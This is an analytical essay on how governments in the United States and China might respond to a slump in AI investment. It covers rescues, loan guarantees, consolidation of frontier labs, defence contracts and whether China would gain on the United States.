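The simplest way for a government to help would be to rent computing capacity on a long contract. A US executive order from July 2025 lists such purchase agreements, along with loans, guarantees and grants, among the support that agencies may offer data centres. But agencies can spend only what Congress has given them, and federal law generally forbids paying for services before delivery, with some exceptions for defence.

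A government contract can help a company borrow before the government pays anything. Lenders gave CoreWeave a fairly cheap loan in December because they expected Meta's contract payments to cover it. A federal contract could reassure lenders in the same way. Congress could limit such contracts in its annual spending laws, but it would often be hard to tell whether the Pentagon was rescuing a supplier or buying computing time it needed.

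**Loan guarantees.** Guarantees depend more on Congress because, since 1990, agencies have generally needed it to fund the expected loss on a guarantee before they issue it. If the data-centre company in the earlier example had a 20% chance of default, the expected loss on its $9 billion loan would be 20% of the $5 billion lost in a default, or $1 billion. J.P. Morgan analysts estimated that AI infrastructure would need about $5 trillion over five years, including $1.4 trillion from alternative capital or government. Guaranteeing the whole $1.4 trillion at the same expected loss rate would require about $155 billion from Congress.

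Some existing programmes could provide smaller amounts. The government has backed a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft's data centres, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*. More such loans would help power data centres but would not repay a neocloud's debts.

The US government could rescue AI firms by buying their shares, as it did with hundreds of banks in 2008 through a fund that Congress approved. The Trump administration has bought stakes in companies without such approval, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that many of its deals rest on untested legal authority. It converted Intel's unspent grants into shares and could look for other grants to convert, but labs and neoclouds have no obvious equivalent. A crash would make shares cheaper, but Congress could refuse to fund new purchases and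 could investigate old ones. Some Democrats have already asked for documents about the government's stakes in mining companies.

**Central-bank lending.** The Federal Reserve has the most money available and relies least on Congress. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its emergency loans must go through a programme open to many borrowers, so it could not lend to OpenAI alone. The treasury secretary must approve the programme, and insolvent companies cannot use it.

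The Federal Reserve could try to support a whole market instead. In 2020 it bought corporate bonds, mainly from companies with investment-grade credit ratings. If it used the same rules again, Oracle would barely qualify after its downgrade in July, and CoreWeave would not. Such a programme would help the companies that least need rescuing, along with the funds and insurers that own their bonds.

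Many Democrats have promised to refuse a rescue. In October 2026 Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a House resolution against federal rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions that fail because of their AI investments (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The resolution, which would not be legally binding, also opposes emergency lending. Senator Adam Schiff plans a similar resolution, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Some conservatives agree with the Democrats, including Horowitz, who argues that national security should not become a blank cheque for companies that borrowed too much.

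These promises might not hold in a panic. In September 2008 the US House of Representatives voted down the bank rescue, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

### The case for a rescue

People who favour public support say AI matters too much to the economy and to competition with China for the government to let investment collapse. Friar mentioned both reasons in 2025, according to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, an Open Markets Institute report by Matthew Scherer that opposes a rescue.

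The worry about lost capacity is easiest to defend when credit dries up while customers still want more compute. Half-built data centres can't train models, and if the builders and suppliers move to other work for two years, later funding can't make up the lost time. Chinese state banks might keep lending throughout, so a temporary problem in American credit markets could put the United States at a lasting disadvantage. A loan guarantee could prevent this, and might cost taxpayers nothing if the borrowers recovered.

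Avoiding a recession could also be worth a lot. In the International Monetary Fund's scenario of a sharp fall in AI investment, US output is 1.8% lower by 2028. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is about $540 billion a year, more than three times the $155 billion cost of the guarantees in the earlier example. But the guarantees would only save that much if they prevented the whole loss. If customers don't want the computing capacity, the government would be paying for empty data centres, and investment would still fall a year or two later, with more public money at stake.

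### The case against

Scherer's best argument is that technology companies can go through bankruptcy in a way that large banks can't. When a bank's assets are frozen, its customers may be unable to pay wages or bills, but Nvidia and CoreWeave don't hold people's savings. A bankruptcy court can reduce an AI company's debts while its data centres keep running, or sell the data centres if the company can't be saved. The chips, buildings and grid connections remain even if the shareholders lose everything.

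He also doubts that one rescue would be enough. AI chips lose their value quickly, so the industry could soon need help again. Congress rescued the airlines after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and they had a much better claim than AI companies to be innocent victims. Within several years nearly every major airline except Southwest had gone bankrupt or sold itself to a larger competitor. AI companies also employ fewer people than the carmakers that Washington rescued in 2009. Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors alone had in 2008. And a rescue would encourage the next group of investors to take similar risks.

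Scherer is less convincing when he says that generative AI is too unreliable to matter much for national security. He wrote in early 2026, and frontier capabilities were still growing in November, according to the Bank of England. The US government has also treated the technology as sensitive, putting export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in June. But even if AI is vital to security, not every company that borrowed to build it is necessarily vital too. Scherer would have the government fund useful military research directly, through agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm.

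Ramzanali also opposes a rescue, but says that if the government does give companies money, the public should get something in return, such as shares. He would rather spend on better unemployment insurance and a public works programme for digital projects. Federal research laboratories could buy the abandoned data centres for the public cloud he proposes, provided they did not bid against each other and push up prices. Both authors would direct public help to workers and savers instead of the companies' owners.

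The AI Now Institute argues that a bailout has already begun, and that it includes tax breaks, government purchases, export support and direct investments. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call a bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 a "covert" bailout. They say it would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law and help data-centre construction, although it does not explicitly promise AI companies public money. Most of these measures date from a boom, when the industry was not close to failing, so "subsidy" describes them better than "rescue". But they make a future rescue easier to hide, because officials could expand existing programmes without announcing a new one.

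Bankruptcy works less well for a frontier lab than for a data centre. A lab's most valuable assets are its researchers, and a court cannot stop them from leaving. The United States would lose little if those researchers joined another American company, but more if they moved abroad or if every lab was cutting jobs at once.

A bankrupt company also needs cash to keep operating while the court settles its debts, and that cash may be hard to find during a credit crisis. In 2009 the government lent General Motors and Chrysler money to operate during bankruptcy, and both emerged within weeks. The two companies received about $80 billion in total. A similar loan to a large neocloud could keep its data centres open while its shareholders and some of its lenders took the losses. This seems a better use of public money than guaranteeing the company's debts beforehand, and it addresses most of the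 worry about lost capacity. Half-built data centres would still go unfinished unless someone was willing to pay for them.

A broad American rescue of AI companies is therefore unlikely at the start of a downturn. Washington would more probably let some neoclouds fail, sign more contracts with the companies its agencies use, and step in quickly if lenders were in danger. A long credit freeze could change that, especially if China kept building.

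### What could China support besides share prices?

Beijing could help companies more directly by having a chip fund buy new shares, which gives the company cash, than by buying existing shares as it did in 2026. The third national chip fund could use less than a tenth of its money to supply everything that the memory-chip maker YMTC had hoped to raise from its delayed listing.

State banks can help even more quietly by extending loans that a private lender would call in. They don't need a new law or a public announcement, so outsiders may not learn that a company was in trouble. The government can also tell state-owned banks, telephone companies and public offices to buy Chinese chips and AI services. This would help a chipmaker with unsold stock, though the buyers might have to accept worse products or higher prices.

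Local governments are the weak point because most of the competition for industrial support happens at their level. Their income from land sales has fallen sharply since 2021, and many have large debts hidden in companies they control. In November 2024 China's legislature approved a 10 trillion yuan plan to replace some of those debts with official bonds. The plan is about 29 times the size of the chip fund, which gives some idea of the other demands on public money.

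Weak growth makes AI more attractive to Beijing as a new source of growth, but it also reduces tax revenue and leaves state banks with more bad loans from property and other industries. If each city protects its own AI company, the central government may eventually have to choose which companies to rescue or pay for all of them.

China has sometimes let a company fail while protecting its production. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked chip group, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. A court reorganised it, and state-backed investors took it over in 2022. YMTC, which had been part of the group, kept making memory chips. Beijing is therefore more likely than Washington to keep important factories and laboratories running, but it wouldn't necessarily save every company or investor.

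### How would other countries respond?

A rescue would give other governments reason to complain about subsidies, as they did over South Korea's help for the memory-chip maker Hynix. It could also lead them to match the aid. If Washington guaranteed the debts of neoclouds and they then rented out compute below cost, Chinese cloud companies would lose customers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, and Beijing would have a reason to subsidise them. If both governments paid, neither side would gain many customers, and the oversupply and low prices would last longer. Countries without large AI companies would get cheap compute at the expense of American and Chinese taxpayers, but would find it harder to start companies of their own.

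Allies could also end up paying for American rescues. Semafor reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has discussed a national fund to hold investments that Japan and South Korea promised in trade deals with the United States. If some of that money went to Intel, South Korea could be supporting a competitor of Samsung.

Rescued companies would have less freedom to disagree with their governments. The Intel papers suggest that officials can get their way without a seat on the board if a company depends on them for money or customers. A company that owed its survival to Washington would struggle to refuse military work, or to serve a foreign customer that the White House disliked. Some foreign governments would therefore hesitate to run their tax offices or hospitals on an American model if Washington could pressure its owner to cut them off during a dispute.

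## Would advanced AI work pass to national champions or to governments?

If Washington lets some AI companies fail, their researchers, models and data centres will go to other organisations. Richer companies could take them over, leaving fewer private firms at the frontier. Governments could also gain a larger role as the labs' main customers, as regulators that decide who may use a model, or as lab owners. Either change can happen without the other. For example, Google could absorb two competitors without doing any more work for the Pentagon, or the Pentagon could increase its control over five labs that all stay in business.

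### How a slump would shrink the field

Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year and spends $28 billion, including $18 billion on computing contracts it has already signed. It has $10 billion in the bank, so it needs new investors within 15 months. If they refuse, the lab can cut only the $10 billion a year it spends on researchers, sales staff and extra experiments. Halving that spending would make the cash last more than three years, but the lab would fall behind and its best people would get offers from elsewhere. Its owners would probably look for a buyer long before the money ran out.

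Some labs have much more time than this. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its November flotation, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company also had about $895 billion of spending commitments at the end of September, nearly all for compute. Spread evenly over ten years, those commitments come to about $90 billion a year, compared with $68 billion in annualized revenue, based on third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Anthropic's plans therefore depend on further growth, but it could probably cover a shortfall for a few years. OpenAI, which is still burning cash, would need investors sooner.

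The hyperscalers are the obvious buyers, though most of them now spend everything their businesses bring in. They could pay with their own shares, but a slump would lower the value of those too. Microsoft and Nvidia were in the best position in late 2026 because they still had cash left over. A lab's cloud partners would also have an advantage over other bidders. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September came through its cloud providers, so such a partner already knows the customers and could hinder a rival buyer.

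A buyer may be able to get a company's staff and technology without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a well-funded chatbot start-up, and paid the company about $650 million, largely to license its models. Inflection continued to exist but stopped competing to build the most advanced models. Britain's competition authority ruled that the deal was a merger and then cleared it.

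An outright purchase by a large competitor would have to satisfy American merger law, which has an exception for failing firms. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in 1969, in a case about two Tucson newspapers. The companies must show that the target is about to fail, that it has little prospect of recovering through bankruptcy, and that it looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. A frontier lab would struggle to show the last two, because bankruptcy might save it and a good model would attract several bidders. If Google and a smaller company both made reasonable offers, the law would favour the smaller one.

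Officials might defend a merger between AI labs on security grounds, as they did when Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket launch businesses in 2006. But the Pentagon would first have to believe that it would lose one lab's work altogether without the merger.

Data centres would change hands more easily, because lenders have claims on the buildings and chips and want their money back. In October 2025 a group including BlackRock, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. In a slump, a similar group could buy sites from creditors at a discount. Such a sale doesn't reduce the number of labs if the new owner rents capacity to anyone, but other labs lose a possible supplier if a hyperscaler buys the site for its own researchers.

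Gulf funds would be natural bidders for both labs and data centres, but a Treasury-led committee of US agencies reviews foreign purchases for security risks, and the president can block them. In 2002, during the telecoms bust, Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and the Singapore state-backed company ST Telemedia agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, a bankrupt company that owned a worldwide fibre network. Hutchison withdrew in 2003 because American officials would not approve its part, and ST Telemedia took the whole stake after accepting security conditions. American officials would probably treat Gulf funds similarly, letting them own buildings and minority stakes but not control a frontier lab.

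Gulf money may be scarce as well. Katja Bego (2026) of Chatham House argues that the war in Iran has made the Gulf states' long-term commitment to AI investment uncertain (in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*).

China has already been through a mild version of this. Dozens of companies trained large language models in 2023, and investors came to favour six start-ups that the press called "tigers". By early 2025 one of them, 01.AI, had stopped training the largest models and set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, while another, Baichuan, was concentrating on medicine. The 01.AI founder, Kai-Fu Lee, predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would remain among the leading developers. He underestimated Moonshot, which released one of the strongest open-weight models of autumn 2026. But if the slowdown in Chinese share listings lasts, start-ups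 such as Moonshot and DeepSeek will have to raise money from the platform companies or the state.

Bego thinks a market correction could also let more companies compete, because buyers would switch from expensive frontier models to cheaper open-source ones that smaller companies can adapt. The number of companies able to afford frontier research could fall while the number selling products based on models a year or two old rises. A severe slump might leave three or four of the five or more American companies that build frontier models, though this is a guess based on their finances, not anyone's forecast.

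### What the "national champions" label means

In mid-November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration was about to name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*). The designation is part of an export programme that the administration had announced more than a year earlier, not a commitment to protect these companies in a downturn.

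On November 16 the Commerce Department published a list, but it named 33 consortia rather than two dozen champions. Three days later, Stan (2026) still wrote in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would be named champions. The benefits in the Journal's report match those of the export programme, so the Journal's sources very probably meant this list. The government has therefore chosen its exporters, but it seems to have been the press that called them champions. In February the White House had used the term for a different plan, to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

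Each consortium offers foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data tools, models, security and applications. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 winners, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*.

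According to the International Trade Administration, selected consortia get help from American diplomats, promotion at official events, priority for export licences, and easier access to federal finance. They don't get an export contract, and none of these benefits obliges the government to buy from a member or keep it solvent.

Federal financing is also limited. The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods and insures exporters, approved $8.7 billion of transactions in fiscal 2025, and its authority lapses on December 31 unless Congress renews it, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). Its total exposure was $34.8 billion. Congress has told the bank to aim to put at least 20% of its portfolio, or about $7 billion, into AI and nine other strategic industries combined.

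With 19 lead companies, the programme if anything spreads official support widely, so its selections do not prove consolidation. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with single deals without offering a full package. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worried in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme would approve sales that companies would have made anyway. The programme's help could matter more in a downturn. A chosen company that had lost customers at home could get faster licences and an ambassador's introduction to buyers abroad, while a company outside the programme would have to manage without that help.

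### Would labs turn to defence work?

Chatham House expects AI companies in a bust to cut staff, raise prices and look for defence and national security contracts, because governments pay reliably. It calls this an economic survival strategy, but says it is describing "only one hypothetical future".

AI labs had already moved towards the military during the boom. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on its classified networks (Martin (2026), *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The Intercept sued for contract records and described the relationship they revealed as intimate (Biddle (2026), *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). So new military contracts in 2027 wouldn't by themselves show that a slump had driven labs to the Pentagon.

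The forecast is doubtful because the Pentagon buys so little from the companies. Its four 2025 contracts were each capped at $200 million, and the companies still had to compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* gives the term as two years. Anthropic's customers paid it about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it takes in as much every 26 hours as its Pentagon contract could pay in two years.

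Even companies that specialise in government work earn much less than a large lab. Palantir, which sells data and battlefield software, had $809 million of revenue from the US government in the second quarter, up 90% in a year, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). Anthropic's total revenue in the following quarter was 21 times that amount. The Army has ten-year contracts worth up to $10 billion with Palantir and up to $20 billion with the weapons maker Anduril, but they don't require it to buy anything. Anduril's president said of his company's contract, "There's no money attached to it". If the Army spent the full amount on both, the two companies would together receive an average of $3 billion a year.

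The defence budget could grow, though perhaps not by as much as the companies hoped. The administration asked for $1.1 trillion for fiscal 2027, 28% more than Congress passed for 2026, and wanted another $350 billion through a separate bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The separate bill included nearly $54 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. Analysts think that bill probably won't pass now that Democrats have won Congress. Adam Smith, who is likely to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to hold all defence spending to $1 trillion. Counter-drone systems and autonomous equipment still have support in both parties, but most of that money would go to makers of drones and sensors, and a frontier lab would get only part of it.

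A small customer can still gain a lot of influence over a company that is short of money. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when the company isn't short of money. Anthropic was left out of the May agreements because the two sides disagreed about safety restrictions on military use. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the risks in its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but its revenue still grew by 47% between the second and third quarters.

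A lab that could no longer raise money from investors would find such a dispute much harder to sustain. Suppose it earns $50 billion from commercial customers and $1 billion from the government, which is 2% of the total. If commercial revenue falls to $10 billion, the government's share rises to 9%, even though its spending hasn't changed. A bank might also be willing to lend to the lab only because of that $1 billion. A downturn could therefore reduce labs' freedom to refuse military work well before defence became their main business.

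### Could a government pay for the whole thing?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in February 2026 that America's four largest AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, three times the cost of landing people on the Moon (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). By autumn, the companies planned to spend more than $720 billion. The United States spread the cost of the Moon landings over more than a decade, so comparing single years is more useful.

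The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2009 that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of GDP in their most expensive year. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that would be $120 billion. The hyperscalers' $720 billion is six times as much. Some of that money goes to other countries and to ordinary cloud services, but even a large correction would leave AI spending well above the peak of either programme.

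| | Amount per year | Compared with $720 billion |
|---|---|---|
| US defence bill for fiscal 2026 | About $860 billion | 119% |
| A programme as large relative to GDP as Apollo at its peak | $120 billion | 17% |
| Anthropic's operating costs at the rate of its third quarter | $70 billion | 10% |
| Request for the autonomous warfare group | Nearly $54 billion | 7% |
| Federal civilian AI research | Roughly $3 billion | 0.4% |
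| The four 2025 Pentagon contracts, if fully used | $0.4 billion | 0.06% |

Congress would have to nearly double the defence budget to replace the build-out. Even if private capital spending only halved, filling the gap would take $360 billion, about 42% of the 2026 defence bill, while tax revenue was falling. No party has proposed spending on that scale. Anthropic's commitments alone exceed the entire 2026 defence bill, though they run over many years.

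A few large research programmes are affordable. Anthropic's operating costs, including the computing capacity it rents, were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, $120 billion would fund fewer than two companies of Anthropic's size for a year. But a government laboratory wouldn't have to serve thousands of businesses. If serving customers makes up half of Anthropic's costs, which is a guess, the money would cover three or four research programmes on the scale of Anthropic's. Each would cost $35 billion a year, or 4% of the defence bill. A final training run of 10^26 operations, at the $210 million estimated earlier, would take up less than 1% of a programme's annual budget.

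A government could take over advanced AI work without making the researchers civil servants. During the Manhattan Project, the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, while the government funded the work and decided who could know about it. Today, an AI lab's existing staff could similarly train models for the state in a secured data centre. This arrangement would resemble the Manhattan Project more in its secrecy and government control than in its size.

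China would start with a base of government funding that has no comparable equivalent in the United States. Bego cites an estimate that put Chinese AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion, including about $56 billion from the government. If every private investor left, Beijing would have to raise its spending by 75% to fill the gap. That would be difficult with local governments in debt, but it is conceivable. The estimate dates from the middle of 2025 and probably counts guidance funds and pledges, so actual government spending could be much lower.

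Governments can also take control through regulation, which is much cheaper. In the summer of 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its top models. According to an executive quoted by ITPro, the company could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. The government did not have to buy anything, take shares or get money from Congress. If a slump left a few weak companies in charge of models that officials considered dangerous or valuable, imposing rules like this would be easier than funding a new Manhattan Project.

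### What it would mean for other states

More state control would probably bring more secrecy. Foreign governments can now learn a fair amount about American AI from public models, research papers and company accounts. If the best models were trained for classified use, Chinese officials would know less about them and might assume the worst, as American officials would about similar work in China.

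State control could also make agreements easier to keep, because a government that directs its labs can promise on their behalf. Consolidating the labs helps too. Suppose the two countries agree to limit some kind of training, and each lab independently has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is about 60% with ten labs and 81% with four. However, inspectors would find it harder to check four secret laboratories than ten commercial ones that publish their work, a serious problem that this calculation leaves out. Open-weight models also complicate any such deal, since people outside the labs could keep improving models that had already been released.

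Civilian use of AI might spread more slowly. The price rises that Chatham House expects could make AI too expensive for much of society. This is plausible if only two or three sellers remain, but less so in a slump caused by weak demand, when customers are already reluctant to pay and spare chips push costs down. The limited supply of good researchers is a stronger reason to expect slower civilian adoption. If the Pentagon or a secured government project takes a lab's best researchers, fewer are left to make models cheaper or more useful in hospitals and factories.

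Foreign customers may also care which country a product comes from. Bego gives the example of Eutelsat, a European satellite company that had struggled to compete with SpaceX's Starlink. Its share price and orders rose in 2025 as European governments began to fear depending on an American supplier, even though Starlink was the more mature system. She expects more countries to pay this "sovereignty premium". An American lab that took defence money to get through a slump could lose some foreign sales as a result, and those sales might be worth more than the defence contract.

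### The case that labs would stay private

Frontier labs' broad customer bases are the best reason to think they would remain private companies selling to everyone. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. No single customer provided more than 10% of its revenue between January and September. A company with that many buyers can lose many of them before the Pentagon becomes its most important customer.

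Private labs also save the state money, because commercial customers pay for most of the research and the armed forces then buy the result for a small fraction of what it cost to develop. Officials who remember how the Pentagon lost a similar arrangement with its rocket makers would have good reason to keep labs selling to banks and software companies for as long as possible, and to avoid secrecy rules that drive those customers away.

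This argument depends on customers continuing to pay. It is strong in a credit shock, when a lab has plenty of buyers but can't borrow. An established company could then rescue the lab by paying for its compute. The argument is weaker if businesses decide that AI isn't worth the price. The labs would then lose their income and their independence, but a government would also have less reason to want them unless it valued the models for intelligence work or weapons.

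A severe downturn would most likely leave fewer private American labs, most of them inside or closely tied to cash-rich technology companies, and give officials more power over what the labs sell and to whom. The US government would need a reason beyond a market crash to create a large state laboratory, such as a belief that China was about to build a system that no American company could still afford to match.

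## Would China gain on the United States?

American officials would be more likely to fear such a Chinese system if a slump had crippled their own AI companies but left China's unharmed. Several analysts expect roughly that outcome.

Chatham House thinks Chinese AI would become the standard in much of the world after a crash, and names mobile phones, internet connections, solar power and electric vehicles as precedents. It bases this forecast on funding and price. Chinese AI draws on state money as well as private investors, and universities, small firms and hedge funds work on it alongside the big platform companies. They favour gradual improvements, practical uses and open-weight models that are cheap to run. After a crash, American companies might concentrate on rich customers and government contracts, and Chinese companies could take the markets they left, especially in developing countries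 that are losing foreign aid and want cheap systems.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, is more concerned with how much the United States has at stake. In an August 2026 article in Foreign Policy, he wrote that data centres accounted for half of American business investment, and AI companies for 85% of the S&P 500's gain that year. He estimated that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had spent about a tenth as much on AI in 2025 as the American hyperscalers. If AI doesn't deliver the productivity gains Washington is counting on, China will have lost much less than the United States. Allison thinks the damage could extend to American defence plans and to other countries' confidence in American power.

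Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias compare America's concentration on AI to putting a whole portfolio into one share, and credit Allison with calling it America's "cosmic bet". China has also invested heavily in batteries, ships, robots and biotechnology, and needs only some of them to succeed. But they do not claim that China's strategy is better, because that strategy risks wasted capital, overcapacity and political rigidity.

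The boldest forecast comes from Pranoy Jainendran, a research assistant at the Observer Research Foundation, in a commentary for ORF Middle East. He writes that the United States "would bear the brunt of the fallout" and that China could replace it as the leading technological power. He also expects a weaker dollar, strained American alliances and more tension over Taiwan. He advises Washington to keep the bubble inflated until profits catch up, partly by controlling the release of breakthroughs that would make existing data centres obsolete. Controlling them would be hard because Washington can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing a cheaper method.

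All these arguments assume that a slump would hit the United States alone, or at least much harder than China. Jainendran says so openly. Chatham House accepts that the effects would be worldwide but considers China better insulated, as Allison's comparison of the two countries' spending also implies.

In *USA und China*, the Princeton historian Harold James disputes the idea that China would gain. He argues that both governments have staked everything on AI, the United States to grow its way out of debt and China to make up for a shrinking workforce. China's population was 1.4 billion in 2025, and forecasters expect it to fall to 1.26 billion by 2050. If AI disappoints, China will still have a shrinking workforce, even though it spent less on AI than the United States did.

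### Would a slump hit America hardest?

The IMF's scenario of a sharp fall in AI investment supports a weaker version of the assumption. American output falls by 1.8% and world output by 1.1%. If the United States makes up about a quarter of the world economy, output elsewhere falls by an average of roughly 0.9%, half the American loss. That average combines Taiwan with countries that have hardly any AI industry, so it is a poor guide to China.

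Some economists expect an AI bust to do fairly little harm to the US economy. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard thinks a bust could destroy up to $20 trillion of wealth but cause only a mild contraction, according to World Journal. America imports most of its data-centre equipment, so when a large cloud company cancels an order for servers, much of the lost production is in Taiwan and South Korea. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics agrees and estimates a loss of 0.3 percentage points of growth.

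China appears less exposed than its neighbours. Its exports of chips and computing and communications equipment equal about 5% of GDP, according to a Bank of America report described by the Israeli newspaper Globes. China also exports many other things, and its households own relatively few technology shares. But Chinese retail sales were growing by less than 1% a year, so domestic demand would do little to offset a fall in exports.

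Figures from the investor Ruchir Sharma suggest that China is more vulnerable. He wrote in Foreign Affairs in October 2026 that net exports, mostly of AI-related goods, were providing a third of China's economic growth while the domestic economy was close to stagnation. This is compatible with Bank of America's figure, because even a small industry can account for much of growth when the rest of the economy is flat. If China's economy were growing at 4.5% a year, net exports would be contributing 1.5 percentage points. Losing half of that would reduce growth to 3.75%.

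Analysts also disagree about what China's $1.2 trillion trade surplus means. Allison treats it as a sign that China has plenty of money for AI. *China’s Moment of Weakness*, an article by Rhodium Group researchers, treats it as a symptom of weak spending at home, which leads factories to sell their excess goods abroad at low prices. By official figures, China's share of the world economy has dropped from 18.5% in 2021 to 16.7%, and Rhodium thinks the true figure is nearer 15%. The American share has risen from 24% to about 26%.

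Rhodium's reading is more convincing. A trade surplus belongs mostly to exporters, so a city government can't spend it on a laboratory. Allison also points to $3.6 trillion in Chinese sovereign wealth funds, which the state does control. Beijing could put AI first for years, but its tax revenue and its exporters' income would be under pressure at the same time.

It is also unclear whether practical uses of AI would protect China. CSIS compared three surveys and got contradictory results. One found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. Another found almost no gap. A third put use among working-age people at 15.4% in China and 26.3% in the United States, though China's larger population still gave it 2.6 times as many users. China also has about 2 million factory robots, compared with America's 394,000. Those robots would keep working through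 a crash in AI shares, but most of them don't depend on the latest models, so they are weak evidence that AI has already paid off.

### The gap in money and compute

American AI spending would have to collapse for China to match it. Allison puts China's AI spending at a tenth of America's, and the S&P analyst puts it at a fifth at most. If Chinese spending stayed the same, American spending would have to fall by 80% to 90% before the two were equal. Even if Amazon lost all outside finance, it would have to cut its capital spending by only 20% to 44%.

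Compute also builds up over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its database and China about 15%, a starting ratio of about five to one. These shares are rough because the database covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity and some Chinese sites are secret.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and adds 50 a year, while China has 20 and adds 10. The table shows each country's compute after two years, ignoring worn-out chips.

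| What happens to construction | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries continue | 200 | 40 | 5 to 1 |
| America halves it, China continues | 150 | 40 | 3.75 to 1 |
| America stops, China continues | 100 | 40 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Both countries halve it | 150 | 30 | 5 to 1 |

China would gain on the United States only if its own construction held up better than American construction. Even if American construction stopped completely, China would still be well behind after two years, though a halt of five or six years would change that.

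China's main limit is also its supply of chips, which more money can't quickly increase. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

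According to Alvin Graylin's Asia Society paper *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), most Chinese models are still designed for Nvidia chips, although Chinese labs have begun to train some on domestic ones. Labs have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Washington restricted this in November 2026, and the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times. A crash in American share prices would not restore Moonshot's access.

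Utkarsha Mahajan, a doctoral student in Pune, writes in The Week that a bust could even worsen China's chip problem by leaving the hardware industry to fewer, more cautious companies. This seems doubtful, because a chip supplier that had lost its American customers would be keener to sell to Chinese ones, and governments are the main obstacle to those sales. She is more convincing in her broader point that China is protected financially but exposed through its supply chain, while the United States is the reverse.

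Chinese start-ups don't have much financial protection either. Graylin describes labs competing fiercely to survive, and notes that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before January 2025. The start-up MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. CSIS counts 48 Chinese share listings in the United States since January 2024. State money would protect chip factories better than it would protect start-ups that depend on foreign customers and new investors.

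### Could Chinese labs catch up anyway?

Chinese labs have stayed close to American labs with much less compute. Graylin estimates that the American lead in the best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, while Levite and Platias put it at about six. If the lead is six months and a slump halved the speed of American progress, Chinese labs would catch up in a year by continuing at their present speed.

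A slump could let Chinese labs catch up with American ones, but they would find it harder to pull ahead. A lab that is behind can learn from published methods and from the behaviour of better models, so it avoids some of the failed experiments that the leader had to run. Once it catches up, it has to run its own failed experiments, and a Chinese lab would have only a fraction of its American competitors' chips for them.

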